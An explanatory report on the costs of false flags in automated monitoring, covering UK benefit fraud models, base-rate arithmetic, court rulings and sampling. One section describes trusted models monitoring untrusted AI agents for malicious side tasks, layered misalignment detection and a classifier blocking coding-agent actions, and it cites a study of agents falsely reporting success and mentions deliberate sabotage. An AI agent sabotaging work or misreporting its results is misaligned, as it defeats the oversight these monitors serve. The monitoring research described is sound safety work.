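# The costs of being flagged by AI monitoring of people and of other AI systems

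## What a flag is and what follows from it

Many organisations monitor more activity than their staff could read, so they use software to choose what staff will review. Benefits agencies score claims for signs of fraud. Employers score what their employees do on company computers, and AI companies score the actions of their own AI systems. When a score is high enough, the software produces a flag, which marks a person, a case or an action for closer scrutiny. Normally a person has to review the flag before anyone reaches a decision. The costs of flagging come mostly from that review and what it can lead to. They fall partly on people who have done nothing wrong, and a fair assessment has to weigh them against the real wrongs that a system that flagged less would miss.

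### From a score to an outcome

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model of this kind to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for money early. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes what happens to these requests.

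The model first computes a score, here the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is above a set threshold, the request gets a flag. The next step is referral, in which the request passes to a DWP employee, who is supposed to decide it. Scrutiny follows, and covers everything that happens to a flagged case before the decision. In this system, the employee reads the available information while payment is on hold. Elsewhere, scrutiny can mean questions, suspended payments, home visits or searches. Finally, the employee approves or declines the advance.

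If the employee approves the request, the claimant counts as cleared, meaning that they were flagged, examined and found to have done nothing wrong. At the median, these requests take one day longer to pay than requests that the system approves automatically. The Department counts a refusal as a confirmed flag when it measures how well the model works, but a refusal is one employee's judgement. The claimant can appeal or apply again, and officials decide the underlying claim for Universal Credit separately. The Department also trains the model on the outcomes of past requests, so an employee's mistake could influence which requests the model flags later.

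Reviewer deference is a reviewer's tendency to follow the flag instead of judging the case afresh. The employee's independence matters because complete deference turns every flag into a decision. The DWP tries to prevent this by hiding the risk rating from employees and not telling them that a model generated the referral. It also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so that a referral alone gives the employee less reason for suspicion.

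Some flags never reach an outcome. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what a referral needs to end: a named person who owns the decision, the evidence behind the flag, a verdict that this person is able to give, a record of what has been paused, and an event that restarts it. Without these, the flag may sit unread, or the work may stay paused indefinitely. Such a pause can harm an innocent person more than a brief, mistaken suspicion would, and the case is counted as neither confirmed nor cleared.

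Michigan's unemployment insurance system shows what happens when an agency leaves out the reviewer. In 2013 the state began running software called MiDAS, which over two years accused more than 40,000 people of fraud with no human involvement and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong and that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. Because MiDAS made the decisions itself, its record is better evidence of the harm from a wrong decision, which a flag can lead to, than of the harm from a flag that someone reviews properly.

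### Three settings

Fraud detection looks for claims or payments that rest on deception, which is hard to detect from data. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the Department for Work and Pensions' estimates of benefit overpayments for 2025-26: £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimants' errors and £1.1 billion from officials' errors. The first two categories differ only in whether the Department suspects intent. A flag is false if the suspected wrong is absent, so a fraud flag on an honest mistake is false even if the reviewer finds money to recover. An agency that counts every recovered pound as a success will therefore undercount its false flags.

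Insider-threat monitoring watches people who already have legitimate access, such as employees and contractors. An insider who steals customer files may use only the permissions the job requires, so software may find no broken rule. One answer is anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a given user as suspect, as Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). This can catch abuses that nobody thought to forbid, but it will also flag an employee who works late before a deadline or opens unfamiliar folders for a new project. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for computer systems in general: hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

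The third setting is the monitoring of one AI model by another. The watched model is usually an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers call it "untrusted" because they do not assume it behaves safely, and it is usually the more capable of the two. The "trusted monitor" is a model they believe is safe enough to watch it, often because it is older or weaker. In the set-up of *Back to Basics* (2026), the monitor reads the user's task and the agent's actions, then returns a suspicion score for whether the agent pursued a malicious side task. If the score is above the threshold, the record goes to a human supervisor. Companies build longer chains. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an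 investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Some of these monitors also act on their own flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call a coding agent makes and can block it. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Each block applies to a single action, and a wrong one may do no more than make the agent take a longer route.

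### Why most flags can be false

How many innocent people a system flags depends heavily on how rare the suspected wrongdoing is. Suppose a system monitors a million cases, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are real. It catches 90% of the real cases and flags 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent cases | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
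| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the suspected wrongdoing is present, here 0.1%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are justified, here 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. More than nine in ten flags are therefore false, even though the system flags only one innocent case in a hundred. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision because both seem to measure how often the system is wrong, but they are shares of different groups.

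For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, precision equals *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small, false positives, the second term, make up most of the denominator. Catching all 1,000 real cases would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. With the original detector and a base rate of 5%, precision would be 83%, so a vendor's test on data rich in fraud is a poor guide to precision in a population where fraud is rare.

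*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for a relatively common fault in AI agents, wrongly reporting success. When the detector flagged the top 10% of runs, half of the flags were justified, so at least 5% of all runs in the test had the fault. Deliberate sabotage should be far rarer, and a much larger share of the flags from an equally good detector would then be false.

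A flag with low precision can still be useful. In the worked example, a flagged case is about 83 times as likely to be real as a case picked at random. That can justify a brief look at a file. Whether it can justify stopping someone's income depends on what the scrutiny does to people in the 92% of flagged cases that are not real.

Axelsson's paper is the classic statement of this argument for computer security. It first considers a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds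 of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of intrusion detection, since even large differences in the detection rate hardly change the result.

The arithmetic is certain, but the inputs were assumptions. Axelsson also assumed that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all. He acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

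A later review from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), found that the problem persisted. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. In another 49%, the rules correctly matched the activity they were written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More accurate matching would not have prevented those alerts.

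### What operators count

Organisations tend to count the costs and gains that reach their own budgets. The obvious cost is reviewers' time. At half an hour each, the 10,890 flags in the worked example would take 5,445 hours to review, roughly a year's work for three people, and all but 450 of those hours would be spent on innocent cases. Review capacity, the number of flags that reviewers can examine properly in a given time, therefore often determines how many flags a system may produce. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explicitly uses capacity to set the acceptable false positive rate for AI monitoring, with no target for precision. *Back to Basics* likewise justifies a low false positive rate by the value of the supervisor's time, without considering the user whose task stops during the review.

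The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the DWP measures its counter-fraud work mainly by estimated savings, which combine past overpayments found with future ones prevented. It puts the savings from the advances model at £4.4 million since May 2022. The DWP also runs Targeted Case Review, in which staff go through existing Universal Credit claims, and tracks the share of reviewed claims that prove incorrect, which was 20% in 2024-25. The reviews found nothing to correct in the other 80%, and the savings figure does not account for those claimants' time or worry.

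The DWP does look at some effects on claimants. It measures payment delays, and its fairness analysis found that the advances model refers older people and non-UK nationals too often. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* treats the uneven referral of non-UK nationals as a possible non-financial cost. Before the DWP had such tools, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment in person before it paid an advance. Compared with that, flagging a minority of requests may well reduce total scrutiny, so anyone estimating the cost of flagging should state which alternative they are comparing it with.

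### The entries in a full account

Scrutiny affects more people than any other consequence of a flag, because everyone who is flagged goes through it. It may be the only consequence for someone the reviewer clears. It can mean a late payment, a day spent finding documents, or an uncomfortable interview with a manager.

Wrong decisions affect fewer people but can harm each of them far more, as the bankruptcies in Michigan suggest. The number of wrong decisions depends on how many false flags reach a reviewer and how often the reviewer fails to recognise them as false.

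False flags also damage the review of other cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who must approve a coding agent's every command stop paying attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a model rather than a study of people, that sending every action to a reviewer who tires is less safe than sending only some. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, security analysts often add an exception to it, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 86.7% of such exceptions in a large public collection were still in force three years later. An attacker whose activity fits the exception does not trigger that rule.

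Monitoring can affect people who are never flagged. They may avoid a benefit they are entitled to, or behave more cautiously at work in case someone asks about what they did. The evidence for this is thin. Gilman draws on scholarship about older forms of welfare surveillance, such as home searches, drug tests and fingerprinting, which stigmatised and demoralised recipients in general. It is much less clear whether a risk score that most claimants never hear about has a similar effect.

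The last entry is the missed case, a real wrong that the system did not flag or the reviewer did not recognise. The worked example has at least 100 of these, plus any of the 900 justified flags that a reviewer wrongly dismisses. Missed cases can be very expensive. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid. That total covers everything that got past all the controls combined, so it does not show how much one model's misses cost. To work that out, an operator has to estimate how many more real cases a lower threshold would catch and how many more innocent people it would flag.

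## Deciding whether a flag is itself a harm

Anyone counting the harms of a monitoring system must first decide whether a flag is itself a harm, and people disagree about this. Some hold that a flag harms nobody until someone acts on it, while others hold that scrutinising an innocent person is a harm even if it ends well. There is also a case for treating the flag as the decision when reviewers nearly always follow it. Courts and legal scholars have argued over all three views, mostly in disputes about credit files and police searches. Many of their arguments apply to counting harms, but their conclusions do not transfer directly because they were settling who may sue and what the police may do.

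### Harm only when someone acts

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court came close to saying that an unused flag is harmless. From 2002, TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an extra check of their customers' names against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, the software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, and put an alert on the credit report if they matched. TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate, so their precision may have been zero.

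Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert in 2011, when a car salesman refused to sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico. He then sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

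The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people could sue for damages over the inaccurate files. TransUnion had sent those 1,853 people's reports to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered. The files of the other 6,332 contained similar alerts, but the majority found no concrete harm because nobody had shown that TransUnion sent those files to a creditor. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The majority also declined to treat disclosure to TransUnion's own employees as publication. By that reasoning, an organisation that refers a flag to its own reviewer has not yet damaged anyone's reputation.

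Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to careful handling of their file, and that violating this right is injury enough. He added that common sense shows the harm in receiving a letter that identifies you as a potential terrorist. Justice Kagan questioned why the majority considered it speculative that the remaining alerts would reach a creditor, since TransUnion's business was selling credit reports to creditors.

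The majority reasoned that time would show whether a risk led to actual harm. A woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely cannot claim damages, but she can sue if the driver hits her. The majority accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm. Waiting to see who is harmed works for a court that awards damages afterwards, but less well for an agency deciding whether to start flagging people, because the agency has to estimate the harm before it knows who will suffer it. TransUnion sent creditors the reports of 23% of the class within seven months. For planning purposes, each stored alert therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching a creditor in that time. The chance was probably lower for flagged people outside the class, since everyone in the class had asked for a copy of their own report, which people often do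 when they are about to apply for credit.

The Court also did not find that the reports on the 6,332 had never been sent out. The plaintiffs had claimed damages for a 46-month period, but the two sides had agreed on who was affected for only seven of those months. The majority called it a serious argument that many other reports had gone out in the remaining months, but rejected it for lack of proof. The figure of 1,853 therefore counts only the people who could prove harm.

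Solove and Citron (2021) argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that an error in a credit file can cause harm even if the credit agency never sends the file to anyone. Someone who knows that their file contains a serious error may put off applying for a loan or a job until the agency corrects it. A record of refusals would miss this loss because nobody has refused them anything. Solove and Citron base this argument on how credit files work and do not measure how often it happens.

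### Scrutiny as a harm in itself

The majority in *TransUnion* listed intrusion upon seclusion, roughly the legal wrong of prying into someone's private affairs, among the harms courts have long recognised. Solove and Citron note that this wrong does not require the intruder to tell anyone what they found. If prying alone can be a harm, then so can examining an innocent person whom the reviewer later clears.

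The law professor Jane Bambauer (2015), in *Hassle*, offers a way to count such examinations. She separates two rates that courts tend to run together when they judge a method of choosing whom to search. The hit rate is the share of searches that find evidence of a crime. The hassle rate is the share of innocent people whom the police search. If a population of *N* people includes *X* offenders, and the police search *S* people and catch *C* offenders, then:

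- hit rate = *C* / *S*
- hassle rate = (*S* − *C*) / (*N* − *X*)

If every flag leads to a search, the hit rate equals the precision of the flags and the hassle rate equals their false positive rate. Bambauer argues that a good hit rate does not justify a high hassle rate. She imagines a police profile for Boston, a city of about 640,000 people, that finds every offender and is right one time in three.

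| Crime | Offenders caught | Innocent people searched | Hit rate | Hassle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 403 | 806 | 33% | 0.13% |
| Theft | 90,000 | 180,000 | 33% | 33% |

The profile is equally accurate for both crimes, but for theft it would lead the police to search a third of innocent residents. (Bambauer gives 28% because she divides by all residents, but her formula requires dividing by innocent residents only, which gives 33%.) Both rows assume that no one committed more than one crime, which overstates the number of thieves.

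In her other example, a sound study shows that 60% of dorm rooms at Harvard contain illegal drugs, and a police officer asks for warrants to search them all. Each search would probably find drugs, but the police would also search every innocent student in the dorms, about 2,400 people. Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, describes a variant in which the officer picks ten rooms with a random number generator and promises to search no others. The expected hit rate is still 60%, but the hassle rate falls from 100% to about 0.2%, and Bambauer would allow the warrant.

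According to Bambauer, one unit of New York City's police stopped 45,000 people in 1997 and 1998 and arrested 21% of them. An average resident had about a 0.5% chance of a fruitless stop over those two years. In 2010 and 2011, the police made nearly 1.3 million stops, 6% of which led to an arrest, and an average resident's chance of being stopped was about 16%. The police stopped some people repeatedly, but both estimates count every stop as a different person, so the burden fell on fewer people than they suggest.

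The simple hassle rate treats every search alike, which Bambauer acknowledges is a weakness when the same person is stopped repeatedly. She suggests giving more weight to each repeat stop, because frustration and distrust grow faster than the number of stops. The rate also ignores severity, though one examination may be a few questions and another a search of someone's home. An operator can use the hassle rate to measure how many innocent people the system exposes to scrutiny, but still needs to estimate how much the scrutiny harms each of them.

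Even a brief file check should be counted as a harm, though a very small one. If such checks were left out, a system that checks a thousand innocent people would look the same as one that checks a million. One might object that counting them turns ordinary administration into a long list of harms, since few people feel wronged when a tax inspector reads their return and moves on. Bambauer partly agrees, saying that most people will put up with an inconvenient stop if it happens rarely. Giving each check very little weight is a practical answer to this objection.

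### When the flag is the decision

Both views so far assume that someone makes a separate decision after the flag. That assumption was doubtful in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

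Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The dispute was over whether a score counts as a decision when a bank then considers it.

The Court held that calculating the score counted as an automated decision because the score played a determining role in whether the bank granted a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if they called the score merely preparatory, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything, and the bank could not give her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

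Article 22 prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them or a law authorises them. The law must also provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the decision and have a person intervene. The GDPR's preamble names the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which governments may authorise automated decisions. An agency's fraud flag might therefore count as a decision and still be allowed.

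The ruling depends heavily on a factual finding about how strongly lenders rely on the score. The Court took that finding from the German court, according to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. The Court set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. To apply the same test to a flag, an operator would need to know how often reviewers follow it and why.

Reviewers may agree with most flags because the flags are accurate or because the reviewers defer to them. If 95% of flags are justified, a careful reviewer who judges every case afresh will confirm about 95% of them. But in the earlier worked example, only 8.3% of flags were justified, so a reviewer who confirmed 90 out of every 100 would be wrong about at least 81 and would almost certainly be deferring. Telling the two apart requires knowing how reviewers treat false flags, which is harder to observe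 than the rate of agreement.

Part of the Court's reasoning also applies less strongly when one organisation both produces a flag and acts on it. SCHUFA and the bank were separate, and neither could give OQ a full explanation. A benefits agency that runs its own model and employs its own reviewers has all the information in one place, so this concern is weaker. Its reviewers may still follow the model as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA.

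The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, monitoring employees' behaviour and profiling people in criminal investigations. These duties do not depend on how closely reviewers follow a score. Article 6 of the 2024 text exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only prepare for an assessment, as a flag sent to a reviewer seems to do, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's reliability or behaviour. A score for how likely a claimant is to be committing fraud fits this definition, so an agency could not avoid the duties by arguing that an employee makes the decision.

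The Act's entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud flags may escape the duties that apply to its credit scores. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) criticise the Act's accuracy requirements as vague and argue that EU lawmakers and judges have not dealt with the large number of false flags that low base rates produce. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties for these uses apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an operator should check the amended text before relying on either date.

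### Flags that people never learn of

The majority in *TransUnion* thought it odd to compensate people for an injury they had not noticed, and remarked that many of the 6,332 would first learn of theirs when the cheque arrived (opinion on FindLaw). TransUnion had sent every member of the class a letter about the possible match, but the majority said nobody had shown that any of the 6,332 opened it.

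People can also suffer the effects of a flag they don't know about. A claimant whose advance arrives a day late has lost the use of the money for that day, even if they blame the delay on slow administration. Secrecy can make the effects worse, since people cannot correct an error they have not heard of. It is harder to decide whether a flag is a harm when a reviewer reads an innocent person's file, clears them and changes nothing in their life.

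American judges have in some circumstances found a legal wrong even when few if any of the people affected could have known about it. Bambauer discusses a 2011 ruling on the National Security Agency's collection of internet messages, which was supposed to target foreign communications. Only 0.197% of the messages collected were purely domestic, but that came to between 48,000 and 56,000 a year, and the court found the programme unconstitutional. Bambauer is less troubled by the number, because it implies that the average American had only about a 0.02% chance of having a message collected inadvertently.

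Members of the public may not mind such checks much. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023 about automated traveller screening. EU countries run airline booking data through software that looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals, and officials then check the people it flags. Each respondent read about a flight or ferry with 200 passengers, some of whom the software had flagged. Police had examined the flagged passengers' personal information and found between one and 30 false alarms. Respondents then chose whether identifying criminal threats or protecting innocent passengers' privacy should come first, given that number of false alarms.

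From these choices the researchers estimated that people would accept false alarms for about 26 in 200 air passengers (12.9%) and about 22 in 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). Women accepted more false alarms than men. The paper cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU. That accuracy implies a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the respondents were willing to accept rates more than a hundred times as high. The number of real criminals in the story, which ranged from none to four, made no detectable difference to their answers.

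The result is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that an unnoticed flag is harmless. In the story, the innocent passengers boarded as planned and never knew that the police had examined their information. Respondents were therefore judging about the mildest form of scrutiny possible, mostly on behalf of other people. No respondent was shown more than 30 false alarms, so the estimates for air travel lie near the edge of what the survey tested. Finns also trust their police more than people in many countries do. Finally, respondents had to weigh catching criminals against the privacy of innocent passengers, so those who put security first were accepting a loss of privacy rather than denying that there was one.

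### Flags that turn out to be right

Bambauer's hassle rate leaves out people whom the police search and catch. This is reasonable for most purposes. If a claimant has invented a rent payment, the interview that uncovers it is part of enforcing the rules, and few people would call it a harm the agency should have avoided.

Some scrutiny is nevertheless excessive whatever it finds. Bambauer cites *Rochin v. California*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the police had acted unconstitutionally when they had a suspect's stomach pumped, even though this recovered the drugs they suspected he had swallowed. Suspending a fraudulent benefits claim can leave the claimant's innocent children without food. Under the SCHUFA ruling, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and contest it even if the score was accurate.

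A reasonable account of harm would exclude the ordinary burden of scrutiny on people who did what the flag suggested, but include any disproportionate burden on them and any burden on others. The effect of this exclusion depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the worked example, few flags are correct, so the exclusion barely changes the number of people counted as burdened. If the base rate were 5%, most flags would be correct, and the exclusion would remove most of the people under scrutiny from the account.

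### What each view enters in the account

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example clear half of the 9,990 falsely flagged people by reading their files, without delaying their payments or asking them for anything. They question the other half, holding their payments in the meantime, and wrongly refuse about 500 of them, or 5% of everyone falsely flagged.

If a flag harms nobody until someone acts on it, the people harmed are the 4,995 who waited or answered questions, including the 500 who were also refused. The other 4,995 would count only if their flags reached someone outside the agency. An agency estimating harm in advance should also include flags that stay on file, multiplying the chance that someone will use them later by the harm that would result.

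If scrutiny is a harm in itself, the tally includes all 9,990 people. The 4,995 whose files a reviewer only read can go on a separate line, with a very small harm assigned to each, perhaps close to zero. This line is useful even though it may barely change the total. If the agency later decides to suspend payments while it reads the files, it will already know how many more innocent people the change would affect.

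Treating the flag as the decision adds nothing to the account in this example, because the reviewers recognise 95% of the false flags. If they confirmed 95% of flags whatever the file contained, they would refuse about 9,490 innocent people, and the account would list those refusals under the flagging system. An operator could also record them as reviewers' errors, but should count them only once.

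## Counting the people flagged without cause

The worked example has exactly 9,990 false flags because it specifies who is innocent. A real agency knows only what its reviewers found in the cases they examined, so it has to estimate its false flags. That estimate can be badly wrong even if every reviewer was careful.

### What review records leave out

If reviewers examine every flagged case properly, an agency can count its false flags and calculate precision from the flagged cases alone. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs the number of innocent cases, but when wrongdoing is rare it can use the total number of cases instead with little error. In the worked example, dividing by all one million cases instead of the 999,000 innocent ones changes the rate only from 1% to 0.999%.

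Missed cases are much harder to count, because reviewers normally open only the files that the system flags. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) faced it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The IRS learns whether a return understates the tax owed only if it audits that return.

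Some flagged cases never reach a finding. Suppose an agency flags 10,000 cases, confirms 3,000, clears 5,000 and leaves 2,000 unresolved. Its precision is between 30%, if all the unresolved flags were wrong, and 50%, if all were right. Dropping the unresolved cases gives 37.5%, which is right only if they resemble the others. They may well differ, since easy cases probably close first.

An agency can also record a result without learning whether the flag was justified. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail, and Elzayn and colleagues explain that it generally disallows the claimed item if the taxpayer does not reply in time. A taxpayer who did not understand the letter can then look the same in the records as one who had no good answer.

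Counting honest mistakes as fraud can greatly inflate precision. If an agency confirms 30 of 100 fraud flags, but 20 of those 30 people had misread a form, its precision for fraud is 10%, not 30%.

Offices use "false positive rate" to mean different things. The table shows the rate in the worked example under three common meanings, assuming that reviewers confirm all 900 justified flags and wrongly refuse 500 innocent people.

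| What the office measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of innocent cases flagged | 9,990 / 999,000 | 1% |
| Share of flags that are false | 9,990 / 10,890 | 92% |
| Share of flags that reviewers clear | 9,490 / 10,890 | 87% |

The last figure is the easiest to obtain, but it leaves out the 500 people who suffered most, because the records list them as confirmed.

### Random samples of unflagged cases

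The usual remedy for selective checking is to examine a random sample of unflagged cases. The agency can then use the share of the sample that involves wrongdoing to estimate the share among all unflagged cases. This works well when the wrongdoing is common. If 5% of unflagged cases involve it, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 250 such cases, and the agency can estimate that the true share is between roughly 4.4% and 5.6%.

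Sampling unflagged files works badly when missed cases are rare. The worked example has 100 missed cases among 989,110 unflagged ones, so a sample of 5,000 would contain half a missed case on average, and there is a 60% chance that it would contain none. If it contained none, the agency could say with 95% confidence only that it had missed fewer than about 590 cases, which is six times the true number. If it contained one, the agency would estimate that it had missed nearly 200. To find ten missed cases on average, reviewers would have to examine about 99,000 files. At half an hour each, this would take nine times as long as reviewing all the flags, and nearly everyone they examined would be innocent.

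An agency can find more missed cases by sampling more heavily where it expects them to be. If 80 of the 100 missed cases were among the 50,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores, 5,000 reviews there would find eight on average. The agency would then have to weight each result to account for how likely it was to pick that case. It would also have to sample some low-scoring cases, or it would never discover a kind of wrongdoing that the score does not detect. Sampling does not help with wrongdoing that reviewers fail to recognise.

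Both the DWP and the IRS take random samples. For *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*, the DWP picked around 12,900 claims, 0.05% of the total for the benefits it measured that year, and asked the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details. The IRS runs research audits that check a return almost line by line. They made up about 2% of its audits of 2014 returns.

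The research audits have revealed patterns that ordinary audits could not reliably show, because ordinary audit results reflect both how the IRS chose its targets and how honest taxpayers were. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used the research audits to show that the rate at which taxpayers understate their tax rises steadily with income. Yet in the most recent years the paper covered, the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

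An agency can also use a random sample as a baseline for its flags. The DWP found its Universal Credit advances model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

### The UK's housing benefit reviews

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils run it under DWP rules, and since 2020 the DWP has sent them a risk score for every claim. For several years it also paid them to review the highest-scoring claims. In a review, council staff check the details of a claim and ask the claimant for evidence.

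The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that these reviews had investigated more than 200,000 people without cause from 2020-21 to 2022-23. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, obtained the figures through freedom of information requests. In a pilot, 64% of the claims the system rated high risk involved fraud or error. In use, the share was 37%, 34% and 37% in the three years, so about two-thirds of the flags fell on legitimate claims. The DWP said it could not comment because a general election was under way. The tool did not use machine learning, according to The Guardian, but counting its false flags presents the same difficulties.

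Official figures exist for the first 18 months, in the DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2024* (2023).

| Period | Reviews | Overpaid | Underpaid | Any change to entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2021 | 88,800 | 26% | 9% | 34% |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 177,000 | 28% | 9% | 37% |

The Guardian gives the rates for these two years the other way round, which makes little difference to the total. About 170,000 of these reviews found nothing to change, so "more than 200,000" over the full three years looks cautious. The Guardian also put the cost of fruitless checks at £4.4 million, which matches about 205,000 reviews at the £21.43 the DWP paid councils for each one.

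How many of these flags were false depends on what the DWP suspected. It told councils that the score picks out claims where a change of circumstances is likely, not those where an overpayment is likely. In 2021-22, 63% of flags were false if the DWP suspected an incorrect award, and 72% were false if it suspected an overpayment, because about a quarter of the successful reviews found that the council had been paying the claimant too little. If it suspected fraud, at least 72% were false, but the exact share can't be calculated because the figures do not separate fraud from honest mistakes.

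Neither source explains why the pilot's rate was so much higher. Councils may have worked further down the list of scores than the pilot did, which would lower precision even if the model was equally good. The score still did better than following up discrepancies between sets of government data, where only 16% of councils' reviews led to a change. The reviews returned £2.71 for each pound spent in 2021-22.

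The system's defenders could also point to a 2023 inquiry by the UK's data protection regulator, which looked at 11 councils' use of algorithms in welfare and social care and found no evidence that claimants had suffered harm. Big Brother Watch, by contrast, treats the reviews themselves as an intrusion. In *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, Test Valley Borough Council assures claimants that being selected does not mean it suspects them of hiding anything, but it suspends the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month.

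### How combining indicators multiplies false alerts

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why a system can make many mistakes even if it flags only people who match many suspicious indicators at once, contrary to what people often expect. A system might check 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places or certain kinds of payment, and flag anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person might have a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator.

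An innocent person matches five of the 1,000 indicators on average, and the number of matches closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of matching at least 15 is about 0.0226%, which produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is far smaller, 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15, and there are about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000.

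Collecting more data produces more false alerts if the threshold stays the same. By the same formula, doubling the number of indicators to 2,000 raises the expected number of false alerts from 226 to about 83,000. Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 with the original 1,000 indicators would cut it to about 0.3. Pollanen argues that threshold changes cannot keep up if the amount of data grows exponentially. They can still help a system whose data grows slowly.

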